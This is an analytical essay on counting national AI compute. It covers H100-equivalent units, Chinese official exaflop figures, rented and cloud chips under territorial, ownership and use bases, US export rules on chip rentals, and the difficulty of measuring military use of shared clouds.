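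Output also depends on equipment other than chips. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran one server with eight B300s on recorded coding sessions. When they added a shared store for earlier results, the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per chip, even though its eight chips added up to the same total as before in every unit. Without the store, 60 percent of the work of reading input repeated something the system had already computed. WEKA sells storage, so it had an interest in this result, but the result is plausible.

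TPP is cruder than the index, but two governments could agree on it from a specification sheet.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

Specification sheets may use different number formats, leave formats out or list higher performance than the chip delivers. The sheets for Huawei's Ascend chips, the leading AI chips designed in China, have all three problems.

Number formats get shorter as developers learn to work with less precision. SemiAnalysis lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so it does the same work at its 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion. For a model that uses 4-bit arithmetic, one B200 is worth about 4.5 H100s, compared with 2.5 in H100e. If 4-bit arithmetic becomes the norm, a unit based on 8-bit speed will probably seem as dated as one based on 16-bit speed would now.

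A reader who overlooks the number format can also err in the other direction. Epoch AI lists Huawei's Ascend 950PR, a 2026 chip, at 2 petaflops, or 2,000 trillion operations per second, which looks equal to one H100. But that figure is for 4-bit numbers. If the speed halves with 8-bit numbers, as it usually does, the chip is worth about half an H100.

For older Ascends, even the rated speed is uncertain. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives 16-bit figures for the Ascend 910B ranging from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, since Huawei made several versions. For its successor, the 910C, it gives 780 to 800 and, finding no published 8-bit figure, assumes that the 8-bit speed is double the 16-bit speed. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of the 910B. Even if that count is exactly right, those chips equal anywhere from 170,000 to 243,000 H100e, depending on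 which specification applies.

H100e is based on rated speed, which no chip sustains for long because it spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, H100e would still be a fair comparison. But ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips deliver what their makers promise, and considers the quality of Huawei's hardware and software an open question. If, for example, H100s reached 40 percent of their rated speed in training and Huawei's Ascends reached 30 percent, the Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count, rated at about 700,000 H100e, would do the work of 525,000 H100s.

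A single correction factor would not solve this either, because achieved speed depends on the software. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) note that DeepSeek designed its V4 model partly with inference on Ascend chips in mind. A model that suits the chip will run closer to the rated speed than one written for Nvidia hardware, and programmers can raise a chip's achieved speed years after it is made. A chip's H100e figure has the advantage of staying fixed. Epoch AI calls H100e an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications, but still considers operations per second the most useful single measure.

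### China's 1,590 exaflops

China's government is one of only a few that publish anything like a national total for AI computing. Its National Data Administration released the total in the *Digital China Development Report 2025*. According to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), the country had 1.59 million petaflops of "intelligent computing power", meaning capacity suited to AI, at the end of 2025. That is 1,590 exaflops, or 1.59 × 10^21 operations per second.

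The figure comes without a number format, so it can't be converted to a single H100e total. If the agency counted 16-bit operations, the total is 1,590 exaflops divided by 989 trillion operations per second, or about 1.6 million H100e. If it counted 8-bit operations, the total is about 0.8 million.

ChinaTalk's estimate can be used to test the two readings. Excluding chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, it comes to about 1.8 million H100e, of which about 460,000 were bought legally, 452,000 smuggled and 904,000 made in China. The 16-bit reading is close to this total, while the 8-bit reading is lower than the figure for Chinese-made chips alone. This favours 16 bits, but only mildly, because the official count may well omit smuggled chips and include older hardware that ChinaTalk leaves out.

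Other Chinese figures make the picture less clear. The table lists the main ones in order, drawn from Gu (2025), who reported estimates by the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur; Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025); CCPIT; and Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

| Who produced the figure | Date | Exaflops |
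|---|---|---|
| IDC and Inspur | 2024 | 725 |
| National Data Administration | announced August 2025 | 780 |
| IDC and Inspur, forecast | 2025 | 1,037 |
| National Data Administration | end of 2025 | 1,590 |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | end of March 2026 | 1,882 |

The National Data Administration's figure doubled between its August announcement and the end of the year. If the figures are in 16-bit terms, the increase of 810 exaflops equals about 820,000 H100e, nearly as much as all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count. Huawei's production for all of 2025 came to 530,000, by the estimate of You and colleagues, so it is hard to see where so many chips could have come from in a few months. In 8-bit terms, the increase is half as large and easier to believe, but the total then looks too small. The most likely explanation is that the agency changed what it counted,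 perhaps by including data centres it had missed before.

The agency cannot observe all of this capacity directly. Gao (2025) reports in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*, a Xinhua article on a national data conference, that a new national monitoring platform covered 857 exaflops in December 2025. That is a little over half of the year-end total. The platform could assign work to 96 exaflops.

An older Chinese government plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, aimed for more than 300 exaflops of computing power of all kinds by 2025, with intelligent computing power making up 35 percent. That share comes to about 105 exaflops, and the reported figure is 15 times as high. China bought and built a great many chips in those years, but a change of number format could also account for part of the gap, since the same chip performs fewer operations per second with 32-bit numbers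 than with 16-bit ones.

China's figure can therefore be compared with an H100e total only as a range, from 0.8 to 1.6 million, and even that range assumes that the agency used one of the two common number formats. The agency could remove most of the doubt by stating the format, the date and the kinds of chip it includes.

### The US Army's weighted tanks

Military analysts had a similar problem during the Cold War. Many of the Warsaw Pact's tanks were old, and a plain count did not reflect differences in quality. In the 1970s the US Army's Concepts Analysis Agency developed a scoring method called WEI/WUV, short for weapon effectiveness indices and weighted unit values.

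The method has two stages. Analysts first give each weapon an index that compares it with a standard weapon of the same kind. For a tank, the index reflects its firepower, mobility and ability to survive. They then multiply by a weight for the whole category, so that they can add tanks to artillery and helicopters:

unit's score = sum over all weapons of (number × index × category weight)

With invented numbers, if a unit had 100 tanks of index 1.2 and 50 of index 0.8, and the weight for tanks were 60, its tanks would score (120 + 40) × 60 = 9,600. Analysts often divided a force's total score by that of a US armoured division to express its strength in "armoured division equivalents".

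H100e resembles the first stage, with the H100 as the standard weapon. H100e has a firmer basis because an engineer can measure a chip's speed, while a tank's index also depends on opinions about how much armour is worth compared with a better gun. The second stage has no counterpart in H100e, but anyone who wanted to combine arithmetic, memory and links into one score would need it. The Inference Performance Index derives its weights from a model of agentic work, while the Army relied heavily on its officers' judgment.

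Critics raised two main objections to the Army's scores. The Congressional Budget Office, which used them in a 1988 study of the military balance in Europe, cautioned that they left out ammunition, supplies, training and morale, so a division without fuel kept its full score. Patrick Allen, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, objected in 1992 that a weapon's value also depends on the terrain, the type of battle and the other weapons around it. A force of tanks alone might do well on a plain and badly in a city, where it would need infantry, but a fixed score would be the same in both places. Allen proposed scores that changed with the situation.

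Both objections apply to chips. A data centre's H100e total does not fall when it lacks the electricity to run all its chips, and an H20 is worth 0.15 of an H100 in training but perhaps 1.19 in inference. Allen's solution works for an analyst, who can choose which battle to assess, but less well for a treaty, which needs one number that stays valid however the owner uses the chips.

The CFE negotiators set ceilings on the number of weapons rather than on weighted scores. Each alliance would have wanted weights that made its own weapons look weak, and governments could have argued about the weights for years. Counting weapons was crude, but an inspector could do it on site. In chip negotiations, a country with many H20s would likewise favour rated speed, which makes its stock look small, and its rivals would favour memory bandwidth, which makes it look larger.

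Any conversion to a common unit fixes the most obvious fault of a plain count, that a slow chip counts for as much as a fast one, but it hides which chips a country has. On the CFE reporting forms, states listed equipment by type as well as in total, and a declaration of AI chips could do the same. From a declaration of 1,495,352 H20s, anyone can work out the training figure of 224,000, the bandwidth figure of 1.8 million, or a figure in any unit devised later. A declaration of 224,000 H100e could describe those same chips or 224,000 real H100s, which would have an eighth of the total memory bandwidth.

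## Whose total does a rented chip belong to?

A declaration that lists every chip by type still needs a rule for which chips count as the country's own. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200s (Tan, 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*). Counting each B200 as 2.5 H100s, that is about 37,500 H100e. Japan could count them because a Japanese company supplies them, and China could count them because a Chinese company runs its work on them. If the chips were housed in a third country, that country could count them too.

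Tanks seldom raised this question. Even when they stood abroad, as American tanks in Germany did, the army that owned them also used them. A chip's location, owner and user can be in three different countries, so there are three ways to assign it:

- A territorial total counts the chips that stand in a country, whoever owns them.
- An ownership total counts the chips that a country's companies, government and other bodies own, wherever the chips stand.
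- A use total counts the chips on which those bodies run their work, whether they own the chips or rent them.

### A world with a million chips

Suppose the world has AI chips totalling 1,000,000 H100e, divided among three states. Companies in state A own 800,000, but 200,000 of these are in data centres in state C. Companies in state B own 100,000 in total, all located in B, and companies in C own another 100,000, all located in C. B's companies also rent 150,000 of the 200,000 that A's companies own in C.

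| State | By territory | By ownership | By use | Everything it owns, hosts or rents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600,000 | 800,000 | 650,000 | 800,000 |
| B | 100,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| C | 300,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Sum | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,350,000 |

The territorial, ownership and use columns each add up to the 1,000,000 that exist, but the order of the smaller states changes between them. By territory, C has three times as much compute as B. By ownership the two are equal, and by use B has two and a half times as much as C. A leads in every column, but it has eight times as much as B by ownership and only 2.6 times as much by use.

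The last column shows the totals if the states never agree on a basis for counting and each reports every chip it has some connection with. A and C both report the 200,000 chips that A's companies keep in C, and B reports 150,000 of them a third time. The sum is 350,000 too high, although every declaration is true.

The best basis depends on what somebody wants to know. The use total shows how large a model B could train this year. But if A and B quarrelled and A ordered its companies to end B's leases, B's use total would fall overnight from 250,000 chips to 100,000, even though no chips had moved. The ownership total is a better guide to what B can rely on.

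C's government can send inspectors into the building that holds the 200,000 foreign chips on its soil, or cut off the electricity, even though it doesn't own the chips or run anything on them. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that states which host compute are better placed to impose rules on AI than states which don't, since laws that reach hardware abroad are hard to enforce and other states may contest them. Negotiators of a treaty that relied on inspections would therefore have good reason to use territorial totals.

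### China's share of the world's compute

Published estimates of China's share range from about a twentieth to about a seventh, partly because they use different bases and partly because they include different chips.

The lowest total is based on ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Google alone owned about 25 percent. The Chinese figure covers chips that companies in mainland China bought openly from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and chips from smaller Chinese designers. Epoch AI also points out that "China" in this data means companies based there, not government ownership, whereas a tank in a CFE declaration belonged to an army.

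ChinaTalk's figures, many of which come from Epoch AI, give a similar result. Legal foreign purchases of about 460,000 H100e and about 700,000 H100e of Huawei chips add up to 1.16 million, or 5.8 percent of a world total of 20 million.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate closer to a territorial total, based on customs records and domestic production data. By this estimate, 72 percent of all AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

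The switch from ownership to territory probably doesn't explain the difference between 5 and 10 percent. Epoch AI thinks that most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China, and foreign companies probably keep few advanced chips there, so the two totals should be close. Differences in coverage could account for nearly all of the gap. Smaller Chinese designers add about 200,000 H100e, by ChinaTalk's count, and smuggled chips add another 660,000, by the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Including these brings Chinese ownership to about 2 million H100e, or again about 10 percent. The October figure also covers a longer period.

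The choice of basis matters more for the United States. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute. Other American owners add to that, so the American share by ownership is probably higher than the 72 percent located in the country. Like state A in the example, the United States has companies that build data centres abroad.

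The highest of the three estimates for China is ChinaTalk's, at about 2.8 million H100e, or 14 percent of the world's 20 million. It includes the 1.8 million inside China and about 1.03 million rented abroad. ChinaTalk is 90 percent confident that the total is between 1.8 and 4.8 million, or 9 to 24 percent of the world's.

| Estimate | What it includes | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Chips that Chinese companies bought openly from the leading makers | just over 5% |
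| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips that ended up in China, from customs and production data | about 10% |
| ChinaTalk, 2026 | Chips in China, legal or smuggled, and chips rented abroad | about 14% |

ChinaTalk's total is close to a use total, but a true use total would also subtract any chips that Chinese cloud companies rent to foreigners. More importantly, the million rented chips also appear in someone else's ownership total. Much of that million is in data centres in Southeast Asia that companies such as Oracle supply. Anyone who compared an American ownership total with ChinaTalk's total for China would count those chips on both sides, as in the last column of the invented example.

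A second ChinaTalk article reached 2.8 million by a different method. It estimated that the work Chinese AI companies do, such as answering users' questions, ranking videos and training models, takes at least 558,000 H100e. It then assumed that only 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment, and divided 558,000 by 0.2 to get about 2.8 million.

The agreement between the two articles is less reassuring than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the percentage chosen. At 10 percent it would have been 5.6 million, and at 30 percent 1.9 million. The 20 percent is also meant to describe every chip China has ever bought, including those still in transit or waiting to be installed. Rented chips are less likely to sit idle, since the customer is paying for them. A total that includes a million of them probably needs a higher percentage, which would lower the result.

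### How much does China rent?

Rented chips are the least certain part of any estimate for China. King (2026) tried to bound the number in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

For the upper limit, King started with everything on the market and removed what Chinese companies could not be renting:

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
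| Without sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services | 16 million |
| Without chips that the leading US AI developers use | 11 million |
| After sorting through a mixed category of Nvidia's other customers | 9 million |

King's lower limit is about 670,000, the sum of the rentals that journalists had reported. The upper limit is more than 13 times as high.

The upper limit is less plausible than the lower one. Chinese companies could rent 9 million H100e only if customers elsewhere rented none of it. King thinks they probably rent around 670,000 if the press reports are accurate, and ChinaTalk's central estimate is close to that, at about a million. Still, the public evidence rules out little. Adding the two limits to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk places inside China gives a total between 2.5 and 10.8 million, or between 12 and 54 percent of the world's compute.

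How much a given amount of rented compute matters depends on what else is counted. King says that a million rented H100e would raise China's compute by at least 80 percent, but by ChinaTalk's figures the increase is about 57 percent. ChinaTalk presumably starts from a larger total because it includes smuggled chips and chips from the smaller Chinese designers.

ChinaTalk built its estimate from a list of known projects. It gave each one a range of possible sizes, added a multiplier for undiscovered projects, and calculated the total many times with random values from these ranges. The middle result was 1.03 million H100e, with a 90 percent range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The biggest uncertainty in the list is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

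The cloud companies could answer much of this from their own customer records, but they don't publish those records. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. King is not aware of any provider that gives the figure to the US government.

Even the location of cloud chips is hard to establish. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census of six large cloud providers and found 187 cloud regions (groups of linked data centres) in 39 countries. Of these regions, 101 offered the Nvidia chips they were looking for, including 27 in China and 22 in the United States. But eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States and none was in China, so the number of regions is a poor measure of compute. None of the ten experts the researchers interviewed, three of them from the cloud companies, could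 or would say how many chips a region held.

The providers may not fully know who is using their chips. According to Tan, they generally say they don't monitor what customers run, and a customer can hide behind a shell company or spread its work across several data centres. A provider may know that a company in Singapore pays the bill but not who controls it.

Rented chips matter to the count because they seem to be a workable substitute for owned ones, even for large-scale training. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. Many of the contracts there run for five to seven years, a large part of a chip's useful life. ChinaTalk suggests that the delay in communicating with distant data centres probably keeps Chinese companies from using them for large-scale training. That seems doubtful,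 because during training the chips exchange data mostly with each other, inside one site, and the distance to the engineers makes little difference. A use total that left out rented chips would miss some of the most important compute that Chinese companies have.

### Who uses Microsoft's chips?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips, so they would barely appear in a total based on ownership, even though they are among the world's largest users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the use of 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly as much as ChinaTalk estimates for all of China.

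Epoch AI worked this out without a list of chips, starting from OpenAI's statement that its computers drew about 1.9 gigawatts of power. It assumed that OpenAI's chips resembled the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, which gives roughly 900 H100e per megawatt. As a check, it made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute, $16.3 billion in 2025. This gave 1.64 million H100e, well within the first method's 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

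Google owns chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use a large part of this capacity because Google rents it to other companies or needs it for other products. Anthropic rents some of it. If DeepMind reported everything Google owns and Anthropic reported everything it rents, both would count the chips Anthropic rents from Google.

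These arrangements affect national totals only when the chips, their owner and their user are not all in the same country. Amazon owns a campus in Indiana with about 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic is the main or only user. Those chips count toward the United States whether they are counted by location, owner or user.

Another problem with the company figures is that "use" can have more than one meaning. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud. When a Microsoft customer asks one of these models a question, Microsoft's chips run OpenAI's model and the customer gets the answer, so Microsoft, OpenAI or the customer could be called the user.

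Epoch AI follows the companies' financial accounting. Anthropic pays for the compute when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to its models, and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI counts those chips as Anthropic's. OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models, and before 2026 it booked only 20 percent of the revenue, so Epoch AI tries to leave those chips out of OpenAI's total. The choice can change a developer's total by about 10 to 25 percent. For OpenAI, 25 percent would be about 435,000 H100e, almost as much computing power as all the foreign chips that China has bought legally.

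A new contract can also change who counts as the user. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue when Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. If a use total assigned the chips running those models to whoever earned money from them, some of OpenAI's total would have moved to Microsoft that month, even though the same chips were doing the same work. The Soviet transfer of divisions to the naval infantry likewise changed a declared count without changing the equipment.

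For a national total, the same question comes up whenever a service crosses a border. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, answers questions for many foreign users on chips in China. If chips are counted where the users are, part of China's compute belongs in other countries' totals, and the figures would change each night as use in those countries fell. It makes more sense to assign a chip to the organisation that can decide to run something else on it. Epoch AI mentions this control as a reason to leave the chips at Microsoft out of OpenAI's total, since OpenAI may be unable to switch them to research. Applied consistently, the rule might also remove some chips from Anthropic's total.

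Ownership has borderline cases too. Epoch AI attributes chips to the company that controls them and does not apply strict legal or financial criteria. A data centre may belong to a joint venture or to a separate company with outside investors, as some of the data centres built for Elon Musk's xAI do. If investors from two countries each held half of such a company, analysts could count its chips toward either country, split them equally between the two, or count them toward the country of the technology firm that runs them.

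Governments have also begun to support national computing projects, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". Sales to these projects made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of the projects. A total that counted only government-owned chips would leave out nearly all the world's AI chips.

Even careful researchers who use a single basis can easily count a chip twice. Epoch AI's ownership data has an "Other" category for the chips left after subtracting those of the named owners. On 15 April 2026, nine days after announcing the data, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error in that subtraction. It had not properly removed Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", so they were counted under both Oracle and "Other". The error added about 1 million H100e, or about 5 percent, to the world total.

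The mistake was almost as large as the total that Chinese companies had openly bought. The correction brought the ownership figures back into line with Epoch AI's separate estimate of all chips sold. A treaty body could check national declarations the same way. In the invented example, if sales records showed 1,000,000 H100e, the body would know that declarations adding up to 1,350,000 were wrong, but not which state's figure to change.

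### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States once tried to set national totals of AI chips for most of the world. In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy American AI chips without limit. China and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy practically none. All other countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, were in the middle tier, which had a cap on how many chips each country could buy.

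Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, set out how it worked. Each middle-tier country could import advanced chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap came to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

A country could double its allocation by aligning its export controls with those of the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, planned a dashboard showing the allocations in total processing performance (TPP).

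The cap applied to imports over three years, so unlike a CFE ceiling, it did not count chips already in the country. It also did not count slower chips such as the H20, so a middle-tier country could have reached its limit in H100s and then bought as many H20s as Nvidia would sell it.

The cap also left out many of the chips that would have been in the country, because companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partners could apply for a trusted status that exempted them from the country caps. A company with this status had to keep at least 75 percent of its advanced compute in the top tier and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

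The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) projected that 7 percent would amount to hundreds of thousands of chips for a large company. Google owned 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and 7 percent of that would have been 350,000, seven times the cap for the whole country.

Companies from the middle tier could apply for a different status, which had a separate limit for each country where they built. Each limit started at about 40,000 H100e in early 2025 and rose to 320,000 in 2027.

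Chips imported for a data centre in Saudi Arabia counted toward different limits depending on who imported them. If an ordinary local company imported them, they counted toward the country's cap of 49,900. If Google imported them under the trusted status, they counted toward Google's 7 percent limit, and if an approved Saudi company did, they counted toward that company's own limit. Assigning each chip to one limit avoided double counting, but it made the country's cap a very poor guide to how much compute the country could host.

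None of these ceilings depended on who rented the chips. A Saudi start-up that rented chips in Texas would have used none of Saudi Arabia's allowance. The rule's designers wanted to keep the largest concentrations of compute in the United States and allied countries, and location and headquarters were reasonable criteria for that purpose.

Goujon and colleagues criticised the ratios and caps as contrary to market logic in some cases and likely to become obsolete as AI changed. The rule had not been enforced or tested in practice when the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. The administration formally rescinded it in November 2026, still untested.

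A later US rule limited exports to China without using a common unit. Under conditions published in the Federal Register, a licensed company may ship no more than half as many units of a given product to China and Macau as it ships to US customers. An official can check this one product at a time, without deciding how many H20s equal one H100. But the limit rises whenever US customers buy more, so it doesn't set a fixed total for China.

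### Renting under current US law

For years, American export controls regulated a chip's owner more closely than its user. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes official guidance from May 2026 confirming that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence for advanced chips, just as its parent does. A subsidiary in Indonesia therefore could not freely buy the latest Nvidia chips, but it could legally rent them in a nearby data centre. Tan gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in an Indonesian data centre.

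Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent out significant amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, so a Chinese company can't avoid it simply by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

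The threshold is 12 million units of TPP, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. If each chip counts as 2.5 H100s, INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be more than seven times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 about fifty times. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

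If the threshold applies to each data centre separately, as Stan's description suggests, a company could stay under it by renting 700 H100s in each of ten data centres. Splitting the chips up would make it harder to train one large model, which works best when the chips are close together. It would matter much less for inference, since separate copies of a model don't need to communicate.

The same rule also depends on location and ownership. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that chips will end up elsewhere. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed, which according to Stan must happen monthly.

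The rules for some chips also depend on what the chips compute. The rental restriction exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a customer. An American company that met the reporting rules could ship chips to Malaysia without a licence for the destination and let ByteDance use them to recommend videos. The company would need a licence if ByteDance wanted to train a large language model on enough of the same chips.

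The rule should give the US government some of the information that King and ChinaTalk could not find. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies now have to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). This information still won't show China's total use, because it leaves out rentals below the threshold and rentals inside the United States.

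Tan explained in May that the Bureau of Industry and Security has few means of restricting those domestic rentals, because a sale of chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would change this by treating remote access as a kind of export. The House of Representatives has passed it, but it had not become law by mid-November. Another bill, described in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but not require them to. Tan suspects that Chinese companies have mostly preferred to rent in other countries because the US government can more easily gather intelligence on data centres at home. The new limits on renting abroad give these companies more reason to consider renting in the United States.

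## How much of a shared cloud is military?

Arms control declarations usually cover armed forces, as those under the CFE Treaty did. A government seeking the same kind of figure for AI would want to know how many chips a rival's armed forces can use. None of the totals so far counts those chips separately. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e for China, for example, includes chips that ByteDance uses to rank videos as well as any that the Chinese military uses.

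Secrecy makes the military share of a cloud hard to count, but even a provider with perfect records would have to decide which chips to call military. A chip in a commercial data centre can run jobs for an insurance company and, an hour later, for an air force. It may even run the same AI model for both, since one model can serve many purposes.

### Where armed forces get their computing

Some military computing runs on hardware that a defence ministry owns. The US Department of Defense's High Performance Computing Modernization Program runs supercomputers for Army, Navy and Air Force researchers, and publishes the specifications of many of them, including the number of processors. An inspector could count the chips in these machines much as CFE inspectors counted tanks at a depot, because they have one owner and stay in one place.

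Cloud companies also run closed regions for classified work. Amazon opened one for Top Secret data in 2014, originally for US intelligence agencies, and another for Secret data in 2017. Amazon owns the hardware, but the regions have no connection to the public internet and only approved customers can use them. Google sells a version of its cloud that can run inside the customer's building, also cut off from the internet. NATO's communications agency agreed in November 2025 to use it. The chips in such a system could be counted even if people disagreed about whether it belongs to the customer or the provider.

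A closed region may have civilian users, though. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. That is about 1.2 million H100e at roughly 900 H100e per megawatt, the ratio Epoch AI used for OpenAI. It equals two thirds of ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power inside China. But the new capacity is spread across the Top Secret and Secret regions and GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud that also serves civilian agencies and private contractors. Amazon did not say how much of it was for the armed forces.

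Military computing is hardest to count when it runs on the same hardware as a cloud provider's other work. In December 2022 the Department of Defense chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract for cloud services at every level of classification. The contract has a ceiling of $9 billion, but that figure can't be converted into a number of AI chips, because the department may spend less and can also use the money for storage, databases and other services that don't need them.

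The US Defense Department's contracts for AI models don't show how much computing it buys either. In June and July 2025 it gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, $200 million would rent H100 chips for 100 million hours, equal to about 11,400 chips running for a year. The real number must be lower because the contracts also pay for engineers and software, but outsiders can't tell how much lower.

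In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to about three million military and civilian staff. It started with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join. When an officer asks one of these models to summarise a report, a chip runs for a few seconds to produce the answer. Depending on the provider and the sensitivity of the data, that chip may be in a part of the cloud set aside for government, or software alone may separate the officer's work from a commercial customer's. The provider can count the users, the questions and the hours, but it may not be able to identify a particular chip as military.

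### A cloud with 100,000 chips

Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 identical AI chips, all in its home country. Of these, 4,000 are in a closed region that only the defence ministry can use. The ministry's contract also entitles it to up to 11,000 of the other chips on demand. Over the year, military work uses an average of 2,000 chips in the closed region and 3,000 outside it. In a national emergency, the government could take over every chip except 10,000 that serve hospitals, banks and the power grid.

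| What counts as military | Chips | Share of the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated machines | 4,000 | 4% |
| Chip-hours used, as a yearly average | 5,000 | 5% |
| Contracted capacity | 15,000 | 15% |
| Capacity the government could requisition | 90,000 | 90% |

The four answers are for the same cloud on the same day, but the largest is more than 22 times the smallest. By comparison, the disputed tanks in the Soviet naval infantry and coastal defence equalled less than 5 percent of the number the Soviet Union had declared.

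Dedicated machines are the easiest to check. An inspector can visit the closed region and count 4,000 chips. But if the ministry shut the region down and moved its work to the ordinary cloud, the counted military share would fall from 4 percent to zero, even though the armed forces did as much computing as before. Security rules would discourage moving the most sensitive work, so the count has some value as a minimum estimate of military use.

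To count contracted capacity, an official would need to read the contracts, many of which are secret. The figure also depends on how the ministry buys. If it gave up its reservation and paid for chips as it needed them, the contracted total would drop from 15,000 to 4,000. A provider can also promise the same spare chips to several customers, on the assumption that they won't all need them at once, so the contracts could add up to more than the 100,000 chips that exist.

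Chip-hours measure how much computing the armed forces use. The cloud's 100,000 chips can each run for 8,760 hours a year, which makes 876 million chip-hours available. Military work uses 43.8 million of them, or 5 percent. If the chips are busy only 60 percent of the time, total use is 525.6 million chip-hours, and the military share of that is about 8 percent. A declaration would have to state whether it meant the share of chip-hours available or the share used.

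A yearly average also hides surges. If the armed forces used all 15,000 of their contracted chips during a one-week exercise, the extra 1.68 million chip-hours would raise the average only from 5,000 chips to about 5,200. A rival worried about a sudden attack would care more about that week than about the average.

Someone would also have to decide which work counts as military. An arms manufacturer might use another 4,000 chips to design missiles, and counting those would raise the military share from 5 to 9 percent. A weather model might produce a forecast that both fishing boats and bombers use.

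To verify how many chip-hours were military, an inspector has to find out what the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes limits on military AI among the rules that states might want to verify. It describes six largely independent methods, including security features built into AI chips, taps on the cables between them, power sensors and interviews with staff. Many of the technical methods do not exist yet, and the study covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips for several months, which would include a long training run for an army. Three million officials asking occasional questions could together use thousands of chips, but their questions would be many tiny jobs mixed in with everyone else's. The best evidence that those jobs were military would probably be the provider's own customer accounts, which the inspector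 would have to trust.

How much computing capacity a government could requisition depends more on law than on engineering. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of others, and China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian resources. Governments with such powers can gain use of a large part of the commercial hardware on their soil, so counting military capacity by this definition comes close to counting all the AI chips in the country.

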